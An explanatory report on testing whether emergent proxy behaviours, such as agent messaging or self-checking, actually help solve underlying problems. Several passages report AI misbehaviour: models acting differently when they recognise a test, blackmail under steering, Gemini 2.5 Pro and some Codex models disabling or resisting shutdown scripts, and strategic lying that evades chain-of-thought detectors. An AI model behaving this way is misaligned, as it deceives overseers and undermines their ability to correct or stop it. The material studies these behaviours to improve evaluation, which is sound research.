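# Checking whether optimising an emergent proxy behaviour solves the underlying problem

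## Emergent properties, proxies and the problems they are meant to help solve

In machine learning, an emergent property is a behaviour or structure that appears during training without being directly rewarded or requested. For example, agents that share a task may start to exchange messages, and a language model may start to re-check its own working. Researchers care about such properties because they resemble parts of larger goals, such as cooperation or sound reasoning, and are usually easier to measure than the goals themselves. Showing that a given property helps achieve the larger goal requires separate evidence.

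Suppose a team wants software agents that cooperate. The team puts several agents in a simulated world, lets them send each other symbols, and rewards them whenever the group finishes a job. After some training, the agents begin to send messages, then send more of them. The team reports the rising message count as progress on cooperation.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained on matrix games with a message channel. In a matrix game, each player picks an action and a table of payoffs determines what each one earns. In one scenario, the messages carried information about what the sender would do next, so an observer reading the log would have wrongly concluded that the agents were communicating. The messages had no effect on the other agent's behaviour or on the game. They were a by-product of the task and of how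 the agents' networks were built.

The same mistake is possible with today's language models, on a much larger scale. Moltbook is a social network, launched in late January 2026, on which every participant is an AI agent. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), some observers took the burst of activity for a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports 6.7 million comments in 40 days. But 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and in 85.6% of conversations no reply ever received a reply. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked instead for influence, meaning a change in what an agent posts after feedback or contact with other agents, and found very little. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* cautions that social behaviour among agents might take forms unlike human conversation,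 which is a fair reservation about the thread statistics. It applies less to the missing influence, since it is hard to see what socialising would mean if no agent's behaviour changed.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Researchers use the word "emergent" in three senses, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

In physics and biology, a property is emergent when a group has it and no member does. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a single termite may be unable to build a mound, but the colony builds one proficiently. Their AI example is a set of narrow systems, one for planning research, one for predicting the properties of molecules and one for synthesis, which together might design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. They describe most discussion of emergence in advanced agents as speculative.

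"Emergent" can also describe behaviour that an individual agent learns in training without being rewarded for it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this usage from their own and give tool use and communication as examples. In a well-known case of tool use, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to barricade themselves with boxes. *A Survey on Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines emergent language as communication that develops among agents through interaction, without being programmed.

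In work on large language models, an ability is also called emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, with a jump that the trend in smaller models would not have predicted. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Pass-or-fail scoring can create some of these jumps. O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, compared four sizes of one code-writing model on three programming tasks and found no evidence of emergence. However, their test had little chance of detecting any. In their worked example on bug fixing, even the largest model matched the reference answer in only one case out of 100.

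Unrewarded behaviour is the main subject here, and "emergent property" carries that sense from now on.

It is easier to tell whether a behaviour is emergent in this sense for some systems than for others. Agents in research on emergent communication usually start from random network weights, so any code they develop must come from training on the task. A language model starts from human text in which people chat, argue and check their sums, so a language-model agent that does these things may be doing little more than imitating. Krakauer and colleagues call the structure that a system draws from rich inputs "knowledge-in" emergence. They would reserve the word "emergence" on its own for cases where the network has also formed a compact internal representation that accounts for the ability. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt that standard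 and add that most of the 137 abilities in the best-known catalogue remain untested against it. Instructions make emergence even harder to identify. On Moltbook, guidance such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist that the agents execute, and an upvote that a checklist calls for isn't emergent.

The label, in any case, describes how a behaviour came about. A behaviour can be thoroughly emergent and also useless.

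### How a reward for one thing produces another

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. At each step the world is in some *state*. The agent observes all or part of that state and takes an *action*, the action helps to determine the next state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is simply a number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing: it assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total of present and future rewards,

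R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total.

Lowe and colleagues trained their agents with REINFORCE, the simplest common training method. The agent plays through an episode, and the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action and makes actions with a high total more likely next time. Messages are actions too, so a message in a successful episode gets credit even if it didn't contribute to the success. This accidental credit tends to average out over many episodes, but nothing discourages useless messages either, because most of these experiments have no penalty for sending one (game theorists call this "cheap talk"). A large number of messages is therefore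 weak evidence of anything when there is no penalty for sending them.

The standard setup for studying emergent communication is the sender-receiver game, which Peters and colleagues trace back to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game. One agent, the sender, sees an object, such as a blue square, and sends one or more symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The symbols have no meaning at first. The other agent, the receiver, sees the symbols and a set of candidate objects but doesn't know which one the sender saw. If the receiver picks the right object, both agents get a reward. The reward depends only on the correct pick, so any code the agents develop is an emergent property.

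Suppose there are four equally likely objects and the sender may use one symbol out of four. At first the sender's symbols are random and the receiver is right a quarter of the time. Sometimes, by chance, the sender uses symbol 3 for the blue square and the receiver picks the blue square. Both get the reward, and training makes both choices slightly more likely. If this happens often enough, the sender and receiver can develop a shared code and succeed 100% of the time. With only three symbols, the receiver can respond in at most three different ways, so no code can do better than 75%.

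Unlike in most settings, the receiver in this game has no source of information about the object except the messages, so a success rate above chance has to come from them. Lowe and colleagues accept task success as an adequate measure of communication there. Once agents can also move around, gather things or otherwise act on their world, task success no longer guarantees that they are communicating, because they may simply have become better at acting. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) states that in such environments one must first ask whether the agents use the language in any meaningful way.

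Behaviours can also emerge within a single model. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, so a phrase like "wait, let me check that" can become common in the chain of thought without being rewarded directly.

### Proxies, stepping stones and Goodhart's law

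The *underlying problem* is what the researcher wants to solve, described without mentioning the emergent property. In the opening case, it is cooperation on shared jobs. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the underlying problem in evaluation or training, such as the message count in that case. A *stepping stone* is a result that researchers value because it makes a later, more important result reachable.

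People often confuse proxies with stepping stones, but the two involve different claims. Using message counts as a proxy means claiming that the count and the quality of cooperation move together now. Calling messaging a stepping stone means claiming that agents that can send messages will eventually cooperate, or will do so sooner than they otherwise would. Either claim can be true without the other. A thermometer reading is a decent proxy for an infection, but cooling the thermometer doesn't cure the patient. Early, useless babble between agents would be a terrible proxy for cooperation, but it could still be a necessary step in training.

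It is hard to judge whether something is a stepping stone to a later result before that result exists. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) give a clear example from biology: early photosynthesising organisms supplied most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, on which many later organisms depend. They also describe a less clear example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It rediscovered several patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations. The discarded patterns may have helped the program reach the better ones, or they may have been detours. The order of events isn't enough to tell which, so somebody would have to train the program again with those patterns blocked.

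Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or algorithms optimise the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point in 1975 about the statistics that central banks try to control. Suppose the team in the opening case gives a reward of 1 for a finished job and a bonus of 0.05 for each message, and each message uses up a turn. An agent that spends 40 turns on messages and none on the job earns 2, while an agent that does the job in silence earns 1. The message count rises while cooperation falls. Any link between the two had depended on agents sending messages to help with the job, and the bonus gave them another reason to send messages.

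This can happen without a bonus. If the team tries twenty designs and keeps the one that produces the most messages, it has optimised the message count by hand.

### Is it there, does it help, is it needed?

To judge whether an emergent property represents progress, we need to know whether the property is present, whether it helps with the underlying problem, and whether it is needed or something simpler would work as well.

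*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of language-model agents, shows how much a proxy behaviour and success on the underlying problem can differ. It splits the data for a problem among 2 to 100 agents, so that none can solve it alone, and lets them exchange information for a limited number of rounds. In one task, each agent holds some numbers and all of them must report the largest number overall. The benchmark scores message volume separately from success.

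The agents clearly communicated. In the largest-number task, nearly all messages flowed to one agent, which acted as collector. This was close to the best possible arrangement, though the prompts included hints about the structure of each task. However, even the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of only 36.9%. From the easiest group of tasks to the hardest, its message density (messages sent divided by the number of ordered pairs of agents) rose from 0.71 to 1.93, while its success rate fell from 62.0% to 11.7%. These figures don't show that messages did harm, because harder tasks require more exchange and the agents would have had almost no chance without any messages. But they do show that a higher message count can't be taken as a sign of better cooperation. Nor can the agents' checking behaviour, which appeared in over 95% of both successful and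 failed runs.

To measure how much dividing the work lowered performance, Liu and colleagues also ran a single agent that held all the data, known as an *oracle*. On the hardest tasks, a pair of agents running the model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 41.0% of the time and the single agent 80.0%. With the data for fifty agents, the team succeeded 0% of the time and the single agent 26.7%. So a team isn't needed when one agent can hold all the data. The argument for using teams depends on problems too big for one agent, and the single agent's decline shows that such problems exist. All three models are open-weight systems from 2025, and stronger ones may well coordinate better.

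Messages sometimes help a great deal. In the Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a lone cooperator loses out, a pilot experiment in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) let four language-model agents send one word each. Among four different models, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. In groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The paired groups gained less because their models could already coordinate on the same choice to some extent without messages.

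Whether agents need to communicate also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget equal. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on a financial reasoning task that splits naturally into parts, and up to 70.0% worse on a planning task whose steps depend on one another. A claim that agents "need" to communicate therefore has to specify the task and the alternative the team is compared with.

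Checks on such claims follow a rough order because the later ones rely on the earlier. Researchers first state the underlying problem and how the property is supposed to help solve it, then make sure that their measure detects the property and not something that resembles it. Next, they test whether the property correlates with success, and then whether adding, removing or altering it while holding all else fixed affects success. If they go on to reward the property (reward shaping), they check that the extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged and that the system has not overfitted to it. Finally, they test the system on tasks that cannot be solved without the capability, compare it with simpler methods given the same resources, and try it on tasks not used in training.

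## State the underlying problem and the claim that the property helps with it

Anyone who treats an emergent property as progress is making a claim, and it helps to write that claim down before measuring anything. The claim consists of the underlying problem, the property, the mechanism through which the property should help, and a result that would show that it doesn't. In a first attempt for the agents with a message channel, the underlying problem might be that groups of agents fail at jobs that no member can do alone. The property is that the agents send each other symbols. The mechanism is that a symbol gives the receiver information it couldn't observe itself, and the receiver acts on it. The claim fails if the group finishes just as many jobs after the researchers replace every message with a random symbol.

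The team has to state the problem without mentioning the property. If it writes that its problem is "too little communication between agents", more messages solve it by definition, whatever happens to the jobs. The team also has to state how the property is supposed to help, because that shows where to look for an effect. In Lowe and colleagues' matrix games, a team that had written only "messages carry information" would have confirmed its claim. If it had added "and the receiver acts on it", it would have checked the receiver's moves and found no effect. The team should decide what result would refute the claim before running the experiment, because once it has seen the results it can nearly always find a reading that favours it.

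Published benchmarks also often leave out the link between measure and purpose. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), short for Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, adapts a method from educational testing. In that method, an exam's designers first decide what the marks are for, such as choosing which pupils need remedial lessons, and then which skills bear on that decision. ECBD includes a worksheet of 20 questions. Question 2 covers who will use the benchmark's results and how. Question 4 covers how the measured capabilities connect to that use, and whether the systems under test could have those capabilities at all. For each design decision, the benchmark's creators describe what they chose, justify it, and give evidence for the justification.

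The researchers filled in the worksheet for three language benchmarks, using only the paper that introduced each one. They found little about who should use the scores or what to conclude from them. The SuperGLUE paper presents a benchmark of general language understanding and counts causal reasoning as part of it, but doesn't define causal reasoning or explain how the two are connected. The HELM paper, which introduces a larger benchmark, describes accuracy as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics, another circular problem statement. Three benchmarks are a small sample, and their creators may have explained these points elsewhere.

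For an emergent property, the answer to Question 4 is who would do what if the measure went up. For example, a company choosing software agents might pick the design that sends the most messages. That choice makes sense only if the mechanism holds, so the mechanism is the part that needs evidence.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

Often nobody can test the underlying problem yet, because it concerns systems that don't exist. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind in December 2025, deals with this situation. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. The team had spent much of 2024 improving a technical score for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate concepts, and concluded that they had learned little from the score about whether sparse autoencoders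 were useful.

The team now starts from a *theory of change*, a short account of how the work could help advanced AI turn out well. From this they pick a *North Star*, a real goal on the way there that corresponds to the underlying problem, and then a *proxy task* that they can run on today's models. In one of their examples, the theory of change is that developers need to be able to evaluate how aligned future models are, meaning how well the models' behaviour fits what people intend. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to see whether researchers can suppress this behaviour in a present-day model that shows it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that researchers need both an objective task, to guard against false findings, and a North Star, to guard against findings that are true but useless.

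When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising a test and then chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" with those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user". The difference is a *steering vector*, a direction inside the model that roughly corresponds to suspecting a test. When the team subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

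Another possible explanation for the 8% is that the vector contains something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it caused the bad conduct rather than uncovering it. Google DeepMind doubts this but considers it important to check. A written claim would address this possibility by stating what result would refute the claim. If subtracting the vector also made the model misbehave in situations where it had shown no sign of suspecting a test, the 8% would reflect the vector more than the model.

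### The lie detector

The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress on the North Star. Their example of a failure is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its chain of thought. The detector does very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but misses strategic deception, in which the model gives nothing away.

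An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead a team. Suppose a benchmark has 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and the model admits to 95 of the lies in its chain of thought. Detector A looks for admissions, so it classifies 95 lies and all 100 honest answers correctly and scores 97.5%. Detector B uses a subtler cue, catches 60 of the lies and wrongly flags 10 honest answers, so it scores 75%. On a more careful model that admits to only 5 lies in 100, Detector A drops to 52.5%, barely better than calling every answer honest. Detector B still scores 75% if its cue doesn't depend on admissions, in which case a team that chose by benchmark score would have picked the worse detector for this model.

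Bayes' rule makes the criterion more exact. Let H be the hypothesis that a detector would catch strategic deception. Then

odds of H after a success = odds of H before × P(success | H) / P(success | not H).

On the benchmark of admissions, a detector will probably succeed whether or not H is true. If the probability of success is 0.9 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a success is no evidence for H. If the test set instead contains only lies without an admission, and a detector succeeds there with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.05 if it isn't, the ratio is 18. A team that gave H a 10% chance beforehand should then give it about 67% after a success and about 1% after a failure. A good proxy task should be able to either raise or lower belief in H, which is another reason to write down the refuting result.

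Such a test set is hard to build because researchers need independent evidence that the model lied. Google DeepMind suggests using naturally occurring cases, such as a model's answers when asked about tests it has faked. Researchers could use a log of the tests to confirm that an answer was false, but not that the model meant to mislead. The team admits that there are good reasons to distrust this proxy task, and that it would be reasonable not to study lie detection until someone finds better examples of natural deception.

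### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo disagrees that research should start from a goal. He argues that for the most important breakthroughs, it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo expects reasoning about impact to steer people away from the curiosity that produces such breakthroughs. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The post concedes that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it, but predicts that researchers will do too much of it because they enjoy it.

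Neither side has much evidence. Newton and Darwin are examples picked after the fact, and nobody keeps a list of equally curious people whose work led nowhere. The team says it can't easily tell how crowded the more ambitious kind of interpretability is.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives experimental evidence on a related point. It applied an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best-scoring members of a population of candidate solutions with small random changes, to simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. The obvious score is how close a robot ends up to the exit. Suppose the exit is 10 metres from the start in a straight line, a dead end stops 2 metres short of it, and the real route first leads 15 metres away. A robot stuck in the dead end scores far better than one halfway along the real route, so the algorithm keeps the first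 and discards the second. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive.

Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the exit and rewards a robot only for behaving differently from earlier robots, which in a maze means ending up in new places. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search significantly outperformed the objective-based search in the maze and on a task where a two-legged robot had to walk. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar comparison on harder mazes. Search by distance to the exit never solved the hardest maze in 100 runs, while novelty search solved it in 48. A third method, which rewards behaviour that departs from recent trends, solved it in 67. Random search never solved it either, so random exploration alone doesn't explain novelty search's success.

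*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) argues that stepping stones, the intermediate results that lead to a goal, often don't improve the score and may even lower it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less its score helps to guide the search. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley ask whether setting an objective in advance is itself harmful.

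These results are strong evidence that a goal can be a bad guide to what to try next, but much weaker evidence against using a goal to judge what one has found. The experimenters still used the objective as the test, counting a maze as solved only when a robot reached the exit. Mazes also favour novelty search in a way that research may not. Walls limit the number of places where a robot can end up, so visiting new ones eventually leads to the exit. There are far more ways to do novel research, and most of them lead nowhere useful.

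Different results refute the claim that a behaviour is a proxy and the claim that it is a stepping stone. A weak link between message counts and finished jobs refutes the claim that messages are a proxy for cooperation, but proves little about whether messaging is a stepping stone to it. The stepping-stone claim fails if agents learn to cooperate just as soon when researchers block the message channel throughout training.

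Lindsey similarly separates the search from the test. According to Google DeepMind, he finds objective tasks useful as a final validation step but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. They found that it blackmailed more. Searching for the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been a mistake, because the blackmail rate was the finding, and tuning the method to raise it would have made it worthless as evidence. The team could safely optimise the vector to suppress the model's awareness of tests instead. Even that didn't settle the matter, since several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail.

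In another project, Lindsey's group spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays, before arriving at testable predictions. The Google DeepMind team thinks a proxy task set at the beginning might have prevented the project from making progress. They attribute the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models that few others had studied, and they don't expect most researchers to have either.

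### Time limits, and attacks on one's own proxy

For everyone else, the team recommends *time-boxing*, which means fixing the length of an exploration beforehand. They aim for two weeks. During that time, researchers can follow their curiosity, but every few days they should step back and ask what the big idea is. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they should drop the approach or extend it once for another fixed period.

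A project the team supervised shows how this can work for self-checking in reasoning models. The researchers measured how differently a reasoning model and its base model (the version before reasoning training) predicted each next word. Big differences were rare and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack and correct itself but was bad at judging when to do so. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

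The team devised this test after the exploration, and they accept proxy tasks that researchers fit to their insights in hindsight. That is riskier than writing the claim first, because someone who already knows the pattern may choose a test that the pattern is bound to pass. The hybrid model is still a fair test, since the word-by-word comparison didn't guarantee that it would work. So a team can choose its test late, as long as it writes down what would count as failure before running it.

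Time limits keep a team from wasting months without progress, but the team can still spend a year making progress on the wrong measure. To guard against this, Google DeepMind recommends regularly red-teaming one's own proxy, which means asking how it could diverge from the goal, what a focus on it would miss, and what happens on different data. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the overall approach but calls this its central gap. He asks, "Red-teaming when, how, and by whom?" and objects that the approach gives researchers no signal when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal.

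Amer is right that the post doesn't give a procedure, and the Sonnet 4.5 case shows why one is necessary. Anthropic's alignment tests were a proxy that had stopped tracking alignment, and a score of 0% looked too good to be true. A drop from 8% to 6% might well have passed for modest progress. Part of Amer's question has a straightforward answer. A team can schedule the attacks in its plan, assign them to someone who gains nothing from a good score, and keep a second measure that nobody optimises, so that a growing gap between the two measures is a warning.

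None of this fully solves the problem, because the North Star concerns future systems and nobody can compare the proxy with them. Attacks can find only the failures that somebody thinks of. Still, researchers can sometimes test a predicted failure early. One way to get a model to reveal a secret is to force its answer to begin with words like "My secret plan is" and let it continue. Another commenter on the post expects this to stop working as models become more capable and learn to watch for it, and suggests giving a present-day model that awareness to see whether the method still works. Where even this is impossible, the team usually prefers to wait, and gives the example of models that may one day reason in vectors instead of words.

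Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism. It argues that interpretability work is judged in two ways, by what it teaches us about how a model works and by how much it improves some chosen metric, and that the second ends up replacing the first. Researchers put extra effort into studying a model's internals, and others then judge their work against less demanding methods that don't.

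The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly, through a prediction that could turn out false. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team suspected that it was confused by being told both to finish the maths problems and to allow the shutdown. They predicted that the behaviour would stop if the prompt stated that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and it did. The explanation may not extend to every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that kind of instruction. The reply answers Yogesh in principle, but only if the team has stated that understanding is the goal. If the stated problem is to reduce deception, losing to a method that takes less work counts against the team's method.

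The stated use can also shift. Ngo suggests that work on stopping models from acting differently when tested could become part of a method for fixing them, or could drift towards producing evidence to convince politicians and the heads of AI companies. The same 8% might be good enough for one purpose and not for the other, so the written claim should include the intended use too.

### A claim sheet for reading a model's chain of thought

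The sheet below uses the lie detector example again. The emergent property is that reasoning models sometimes reveal in their chain of thought that they are about to mislead someone, although nobody rewarded them for revealing it. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would set its own before collecting data.

| Entry | Claim |
|---|---|
| Underlying problem | Operators cannot tell when an AI system is deliberately misleading them, especially if it takes care to avoid detection. |
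| Emergent property | The model's chain of thought contains traces of a coming lie. |
| Mechanism | To lie, the model has to keep track of the truth and compose something different. It does part of this work in its chain of thought, where a detector can read it. |
| Intended use | A company's safety team holds back the answers that the detector flags, and a person checks them. |
| Proxy task | Ask a coding agent whether its tests passed, and have the detector flag the false answers. The test log, which the detector never sees, shows which answers are false. |
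| What counts as success | Only false answers without an explicit admission count. The detector must catch at least 60% of them while flagging at most 5% of true answers. |
| Refuting result | With the same rate of false alarms, the detector catches no more of these answers than a detector that reads only the final answer. |
| Known weaknesses | The agent may be mistaken and not lying. A model that expects someone to read its chain of thought may leave the traces out. |
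| Attack on the proxy | Once a month, a colleague outside the project tells the agent to hide its intentions and collects 50 new false answers. If the detector catches less than half as large a share of these as before, the team stops using the proxy task and revises it. |
| Time limit | Two weeks, with one possible extension of two weeks. |

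## Check that the measure detects the property and not a look-alike

Once a team has written down its claim, it needs a way to detect the property, but many measures also respond to things that only resemble it. The message count rises both when agents coordinate and when they send meaningless messages. A model can pass a test of good conduct because it behaves well or because it has recognised that it is being tested.

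Lowe and colleagues, whose matrix games opened this report, argue that communication requires both *positive signalling* and *positive listening*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, so that someone reading them could learn something about the agent. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent would change its behaviour. When they reviewed the measures that researchers were using, they found only one designed to detect listening. Their experiments show that signalling is not evidence of listening, even though an agent would seem to have no reason to signal if nobody responded.

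### Signalling with nobody listening

In their games, two agents each have 2, 4 or 8 possible actions, and each can see both agents' payoffs. One agent, picked at random, sends a symbol. The other reads it and sends one back, and then both act at the same time. Their interests partly overlap, so knowing what the other agent is about to do can help. The vocabulary has 4, 6 or 10 symbols, slightly more than the number of actions.

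When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. They settled on a single action or, in games where one agent's gain is the other's loss, cycled between actions. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for each round. This made the other agent's move harder to predict, so messages could be useful.

To detect signalling, they used *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

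SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) · ln[ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends m and then does a, while p(a) and p(m) are the overall shares of that action and that message. If messages are unrelated to actions, p(a, m) equals p(a) · p(m), so every logarithm and the total are 0. The more a message reveals about the next action, the higher the score.

With random payoffs, speaker consistency was about 0.2 in the smallest games and 0.5 in the larger ones, compared with at most 0.016 for random messages. A chart of one pair's messages and actions showed one agent clearly announcing its next move.

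The researchers then measured listening with the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). They took one game at a time, kept everything else in it fixed, fed the listener each possible message in turn and recorded how its action probabilities changed. For a single game,

CIC = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) · p(a | m) · ln[ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

where p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m in this game, p(a | m) is the probability that the listener does a after receiving m, and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over the messages, weighted by p(m). The researchers averaged the result over 1,000 test games.

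In 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the result was within 2% of the value for a message with no effect. The formula gives 0 for such a message, but the published values are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three sizes. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols, so the way the code normalises the probabilities probably added a constant. The average result was only 0.022 above the no-effect value in the smallest games and even closer to it in the others.

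### Where the signal came from

To find out why the agents signalled at all, Lowe and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a system to see what depends on it. The table gives speaker consistency in each case.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Each agent receives a random symbol in place of the real message | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
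| The part of the network that picks messages is never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Messages and actions come from separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

When random symbols replaced the real messages, nothing an agent sent could affect the other agent or the rewards. Speaker consistency stayed the same, so the agents had developed the signals for some reason other than their usefulness.

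The design of the networks explains the signals. In the normal condition, the same layers feed two outputs, one that picks actions and one that picks symbols. To choose actions well, these layers have to separate situations that call for different actions. The symbol output therefore tends to give different symbols for different actions, even if its own weights are random. Most of the effect went away when separate networks picked the actions and symbols. Lowe and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they say the effect disappears completely, because about a quarter of it remained in the games with 4 actions.

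The agents might still have used these accidental signals, since information about an opponent is usually useful. The researchers tested this by training small classifiers to predict the opponent's action from what an agent sees, with and without the opponent's message. Removing the message made little difference, because both agents can see all the payoffs, which already reveal most of what the message would. The same pattern appeared when the researchers switched to a different training algorithm and gave the agents a memory of the last five rounds.

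Lowe and colleagues conjecture that this could happen wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design, but they don't claim that it happens often. Agents built on a language model also produce messages and actions with one network, so a correlation between what such an agent writes and what it does next isn't evidence that another agent is using the text.

### A worked example

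Suppose the payoffs make "left" the best action for both agents in half of all rounds and "right" the best action in the other half. Both agents see the payoffs and always choose the best action. The sender sends symbol 1 in 90% of left rounds and symbol 2 in 90% of right rounds, but the receiver ignores the symbols.

In 100 rounds, we would expect 45 with symbol 1 and left, 5 with symbol 2 and left, 5 with symbol 1 and right, and 45 with symbol 2 and right. Each symbol and each action occurs half the time, so p(a) · p(m) is always 0.25, and

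SC = 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The highest possible score with two equally common actions is ln 2, or 0.693, so the messages carry a lot of information about the sender's next action.

In a left round, the receiver plays left with probability 1 after either symbol. The average p(left) is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, and every logarithm in the causal influence calculation is ln(1 / 1) = 0. The logarithms are also 0 in right rounds, so the causal influence is 0.

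The one existing measure meant to detect listening, *instantaneous coordination*, fails here. It uses the same formula as speaker consistency but compares the sender's message with the receiver's action. The receiver follows the same payoffs as the sender, so the counts are again 45, 5, 5 and 45 and the score is again 0.368, even though the receiver never used a symbol. Lowe and colleagues list a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening, but that holds only if nothing that both agents can see drives both the message and the action.

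Instantaneous coordination can also miss real listening. Lowe and colleagues describe a sender that always announces its move truthfully and a receiver that always picks the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, the best reply to any announcement is left half the time and right half the time. Averaged over many games, the message appears unrelated to the receiver's action, so the score is 0. Causal influence avoids both errors because it compares different messages within the same game.

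Causal influence can also miss a receiver's dependence on messages, because it weights each symbol by its probability, p(m). Suppose the sender in the example becomes perfectly consistent and the receiver starts to follow the symbols and ignore the payoffs. In a left round, p(1) is now 1, so p(left) equals p(left | 1), and the causal influence is 0 even though the receiver's action depends entirely on the message. Giving every symbol the same weight fixes this. This receiver then scores 0.693, and one that ignores the symbols still scores 0. The measure also covers only the listener's next action. For effects that take longer, Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a sample of messages and following the other agents' behaviour over several steps. Some researchers have also used influence as a training reward, which causes other problems.

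### Scores that create a jump

A measure can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used "emergent" for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of score produces many of these jumps.

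Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Answers that match exactly | Average number of wrong tokens |
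|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 |

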